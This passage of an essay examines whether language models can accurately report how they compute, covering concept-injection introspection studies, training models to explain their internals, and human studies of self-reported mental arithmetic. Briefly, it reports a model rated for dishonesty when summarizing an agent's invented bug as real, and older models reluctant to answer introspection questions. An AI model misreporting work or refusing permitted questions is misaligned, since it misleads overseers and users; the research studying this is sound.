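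The best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. When there was no injection, none of the publicly released models falsely reported one in 100 trials. A model that was guessing would have made false reports too, so even this low success rate is evidence of some ability. Still, Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

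Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" just because of the stimulation. To exclude this, Lindsey requires that the model represent the fact that it has the thought before it puts the thought into words. The model is therefore asked whether it notices anything, because answering yes or no takes more than a tendency to say "love". Lindsey regards the answers as indirect evidence of such a representation, because the experiments didn't find one inside the network.

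Gurnee and colleagues used an easier version. They began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, and the model had to name the thought. With nothing injected, the most likely completion was "elephant". This illustrates a general problem with self-explanations, which is that a model that has to complete a report will do so whether or not there is anything to report. When the researchers added the J-space pattern for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, it named lightning instead. The word didn't start appearing elsewhere in the reply, so the pattern wasn't simply making the model more likely to say "lightning" at every point.

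This version tests whether a model can identify a thought, but not whether it can detect one, because the researchers had already told it, in effect, that there was something to find. That helps explain why it succeeded in more than half of trials. The researchers also used this version to look for the route from the earlier activity to the report. Attention heads copy information between positions, and the researchers found a small group that were especially good at copying J-space patterns. Switching off these heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce it.

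This account of causal access is much more specific than earlier experiments could give, because it identifies heads in the network that carry the information. But if the rough total in a sum never enters the J-space, these heads may have little to carry, and the model may instead repeat what people usually say about addition.

An injection is also artificial and often strong. It adds something extra to the network, whereas an estimate of 92 is part of how the model normally adds and wouldn't stand out. Lindsey found that noticing injected thoughts was most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the test with "bread" depended on an earlier layer. If these two abilities rely on different processes, a model that has both might still be unable to say how it adds.

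The same experiments suggest that the limit varies between models and with training. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions of them that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests did better. Both versions came from the same underlying network, so part of the older models' apparent inability was unwillingness to answer.

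### Training models to describe themselves

If self-report depends partly on training, researchers can try to train it directly. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict features of their own behaviour, such as whether their answer to a hypothetical prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. As a control, they trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, and its predictions adjusted when the researchers changed that behaviour by further training. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

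A model can predict its own answers without knowing how it reaches them. For example, it could predict the last digit of its answer to 36+59 by adding the numbers and looking at the result. It would be right every time without learning whether it had carried the 1.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by Li, Guo and colleagues, comes closer. It trained models to describe what an internal feature stands for, predict what would happen if someone changed a piece of internal activity, and say which parts of an input had influenced an output. The correct answers used in training came from existing tools for looking inside networks. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could do these tasks to some extent on new cases. A model generally explained itself better than another model explained it, even when the other model was more capable.

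That advantage is important because an outside model can learn general facts about how networks behave but has no access to the other network's activity. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, an outside model did just as well. The results don't contradict each other, because a model may have an advantage in describing its features without having one in predicting how it will react to a different prompt.

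Training a model on its explanations may also change its computation. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it should do, and trained it only on its replies. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarize work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in its J-space, and when the researchers suppressed 176 patterns of this kind, the score rose to 0.22.

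An explanation could therefore become more faithful either because the model learns to describe its computation or because the computation changes to match the description more closely. Someone who trained a model to explain sums by carrying would have to trace its additions again afterwards to see whether its method had changed. It seems unlikely that training on a few thousand explanations would replace a method the model had learned from a vast amount of text, but the result with Haiku 4.5 is a reason to check.

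None of these studies trained a model to say how it adds. Li and colleagues' method would require correct descriptions to train on, and the existing descriptions of how models add are incomplete and partly disputed. The model might also learn a new stock answer. If it replied "I combined a rough total with an exact last digit" to every question about addition, it would probably be closer to the truth about 36+59 than Claude 3.5 Haiku was, but only by luck. To prevent this, the training would have to include sums that the model does by different methods.

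## How accurately people report their own mental arithmetic

Psychologists have tested people's accounts of their own thinking for decades, often using mental arithmetic. They have found clear errors, but people describe their arithmetic more accurately than a common reply to the finding about Claude suggests. The reply is that people also misreport their methods. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by rounding may still say that they carried the 1, because that is how they learned to explain sums at school. If so, it seems unfair to hold a language model to a standard that people don't meet.

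### Stockings, cords and a job applicant

The best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own reasoning is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

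They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. Many thought of swinging one cord like a pendulum only after Maier had casually set a cord moving. Fewer than a third of them mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had seen a useless hint first, and all of them said it had helped.

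Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused the result. The answer can still be right. In another study, women read about a job applicant, judged her on several qualities and said how facts such as her academic record had affected each judgement. The researchers had varied these facts, so they knew the real effects. For judgements of intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the correlation was 0.98 for outsiders who had never seen the application and guessed how such facts would influence someone. For how much the women liked the applicant, their reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects.

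Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. If Claude explained a sum by saying it "carried the 1", the explanation would fail this test even if it were true, because anyone who went to school would guess the same.

These studies don't apply directly to sums. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they mostly asked why people had made a choice, not how they had worked something out. They also accept that people can often report the intermediate results of their thinking, and that reports tend to be accurate where a culture teaches explicit rules. Column addition has both intermediate results and explicitly taught rules. Someone who thinks "fifteen, carry one, nine" may be able to report exactly that, with no idea how they got fifteen from 6 and 9.

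### What a fast answer rules out

To check someone's account of their mental arithmetic, psychologists need independent evidence. They most often use response times, because different methods take different amounts of time. For example, a child can solve 18+25−25 by adding 25 and then subtracting it, or by noticing that the 25s cancel and just saying 18. Problems like 18+25−21, where nothing cancels, show how long the child needs to calculate. If that is about twelve seconds and the child answers 18+25−25 in two, the child almost certainly didn't calculate.

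*Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries* (Siegler and Stern, 1998) applied this reasoning to German second graders. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) gives the details. Thirty-one children who did not use the shortcut at first solved such problems once a week for eight weeks and explained each answer right after giving it. The researchers counted an answer as unconscious use of the shortcut if the child gave it within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but claimed to have added and subtracted.

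Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported it. Answers took 12 seconds on average on the three problems before a child's first unreported use of the shortcut, and less than 3 seconds with it. In several sessions, some of the children had practised only problems where the shortcut worked. These children used it without reporting it 80% of the time on the three problems just before they first reported it.

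This is the closest human parallel to Claude's explanation of 36+59, since the children gave the standard account of a calculation they hadn't done. The response times show that the account was wrong, but not why the children gave it. A child might have noticed the shortcut and still said "I added and subtracted" because that seemed to be the right answer in a maths exercise. Claude, too, might have given the standard account because it seemed to be the right answer, not because it was unaware of its method.

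The children's inaccurate reports were also a stage that they passed through, usually within the study. Siegler describes a computer model of this change in which a child can put a method into words once the following quantity passes a threshold:

number of times used × average time taken

A method that takes 2 seconds would need six times as many uses as one that takes 12 seconds before children could describe it. This would explain why the children could describe slow calculation from the start but not a quick new shortcut. But the researchers built the model to reproduce these results, so its success is weak evidence that the formula is right.

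### Adults adding two-digit numbers

Adults work out some basic sums rather than remembering the answers. *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (Metcalfe, 2010) cites studies in which adults reported counting or using another procedure, such as solving 6+7 as 6+6+1, for about 20% to 30% of single-digit additions. Because the method varies, researchers can test whether the reports vary with it.

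Tschentscher and Hauk (2015), in *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects*, asked participants how they had solved sums. These included pairs of numbers between 21 and 59, a range that contains both 36 and 59. Participants pressed a button as soon as they knew an answer, then picked it from two options shown for three-quarters of a second. They then said whether they had known the answer or had calculated it in one, two, three or more steps. Working out 27+36 as 20+30+7+6, for instance, counted as three steps.

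The reports matched the times well. An addition that a person said they had recalled was faster than one they said they had calculated in about 88% of such pairs, where chance would be 50%. The reports also predicted addition times better than the size of the total did, accounting for 23% of the variation compared with 10%. This comes close to the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed, because an outsider could see the size of the numbers but not what the person did with them. For multiplication, the reports had no significant advantage.

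Two things weaken this evidence a little. The researchers analysed 19 of their 21 participants, leaving out two who never reported recalling an answer, although their times were normal. Those two may have been people whose reports are inaccurate. Participants could also have noticed that an answer was slow and inferred that they must have calculated it. Siegler's children evidently didn't reason like that, because they claimed to have calculated answers they gave in under three seconds.

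Training studies offer a stronger check, because researchers can change the method people are likely to use. Grabner and De Smedt (2012), in *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, had people practise a set of multiplication problems, which should lead them to remember the answers. Afterwards, participants reported recalling the answer for 50% of the practised problems they got right and 9% of the others. Across these and a set of spatial problems, practice cut the average time from 2.47 to 1.47 seconds. In *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, people were faster on problems they said they could recall than on those they said they had to calculate (1.98 against 2.26 seconds), even though they filled in the questionnaire on their methods in a separate session.

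Children's accounts are also fairly accurate. The reports of 106 Dutch pupils in *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* largely fitted known patterns of speed, accuracy and error. In *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory* (2008), children and observers agreed almost perfectly about how the children had added, with a score of 0.948 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. But this agreement is better evidence for methods an observer can see, such as counting on fingers, than for those they can't, such as remembering a fact.

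### Where people look, and what their brains do

Response times can't distinguish between two methods that take equally long, as column addition and rounding might for a practised adult, but eye movements can sometimes help. Goettfried and Zamarian (2025), in *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, review a study in which younger and older adults added three-digit numbers such as 519 and 461. People looked longer at the hundreds digits when they started with the hundreds, and longer at the units digits when they started with the units. This held whether the researchers assigned the method or people chose and reported their own, though the difference was less distinct in older adults.

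Eye movements also provide evidence of carrying. In another study in the review, people checked proposed answers to sums with a carry, such as 18+27, and without one, such as 13+32. They looked at the units digits longer and more often when there was a carry, and the timing suggested that they first worked out the exact total of the units to see whether they needed to carry. This research gives some reason to believe adults who say that they carried the 1. Researchers looking inside language models have not found equally clear evidence of carrying when a model answers directly.

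Brain imaging results are also consistent with people's reports. Studies have often found different brain activity for addition and multiplication. Tschentscher and Hauk cite their own earlier imaging study, in which these differences disappeared when they compared problems that people reported solving in similar ways. If people had mostly invented their reports, sorting the problems by those reports should not have had this effect.

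Even an accurate report may be incomplete. *The Obligatory Activation of Practiced Complex Multiplication Facts* (Tronsky, 2016) describes an experiment in which people saw two numbers, such as 3 and 4, then said whether a third number matched either of them. They were slower to reject 7, apparently because they had added 3 and 4 without meaning to. An adult who calculates a sum in steps might therefore also recall the answer automatically but report only the steps.

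### How the question affects the report

People's accounts of their arithmetic also depend on how researchers ask for them. The standard source for this criticism, *Telling stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001), showed that instructions can bias adults towards reporting recall more or less often. Figures such as the 20% to 30% for calculation therefore partly reflect the wording of the instructions, so comparing them between studies is risky.

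Asking people how they did a sum can change the method they use as well as what they report. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, had 64 adults multiply single digits, sometimes with instructions to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. Half of them also had to describe their methods. These demands influenced the less fluent participants most, and according to Tschentscher and Hauk, having to report affected both their speed and their errors. In *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols*, 99 fourteen-year-olds answered the same six questions twice, a week apart. The 58 who wrote their explanations used a different mix of methods from the 41 who gave them aloud. A person might therefore accurately report a method that they used only because they expected to explain it. Claude's explanation doesn't have this problem, because Claude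 was asked for it after answering 95.

Thevenot and colleagues were dissatisfied with self-reports and in 2007 proposed a test to replace them. After solving a sum, people see a number and say whether it was part of the problem. Someone who solves 5+6 by first adding 5 and 5 has had to think of 10, which should make it harder to recognise the original numbers. People should therefore recognise those numbers more slowly when they calculated the answer than when they recalled it.

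Metcalfe found problems with this test. Adults took 390 milliseconds longer to recognise a number after a large addition than after comparing large numbers. But they were also 162 milliseconds slower to say whether a new number was odd or even, which doesn't require remembering the sum. Up to about 40% of the delay may therefore come from the effort of switching away from a hard task. In later experiments, the test showed no difference between addition and multiplication, although people's own reports, brain imaging and studies of brain injury all suggest that people calculate more when they add. Metcalfe concluded that the test was not a reliable substitute for asking people how they got their answers. Researchers studying language models face a similar difficulty, because probes and interventions can be misleading.

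### Does it matter that people do it too?

The reply is right that language models aren't alone in wrongly explaining how they reached a correct answer. The children in Siegler and Stern's study did so repeatedly. Claude's explanation alone doesn't show that it lacks some general ability that every person has.

Errors in people's reports don't make Claude's explanation any more faithful. A child who says "I added and subtracted" after using a shortcut has also given an unfaithful explanation. People's accuracy does matter if the claim is that users should trust a model's account as much as a person's. People report their mental arithmetic accurately enough that researchers use these reports to predict response times and sort brain scans.

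Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people often draw on explanations that their culture supplies, and a model that learned to explain sums by imitating human writing would learn the same ones. The explanation that they carried the one suits people fairly well, because they learn column addition by following its steps, and many go on using them. Claude didn't have to learn addition that way, so the same explanation can be a poor guess about Claude's method even where it would be a reasonable guess about a stranger's.

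Some checks psychologists use, such as timing the answer, don't work on a model. A model gives a one-word answer in a single forward pass through the same layers whether it carries, estimates or remembers, so its speed is almost no evidence of the method.

Researchers could still copy the design of the human studies, which compare many reports by the same person. If tracing showed that a model used a shortcut for sums like 36+60 and two parallel pathways for sums like 36+59, they could prompt it to explain several hundred of each and check whether its explanations distinguished the two groups, as people's reports distinguish recall from calculation. On the scale where Tschentscher and Hauk's participants reached 88%, a model that gave carrying the 1 as its explanation every time would score 50%.
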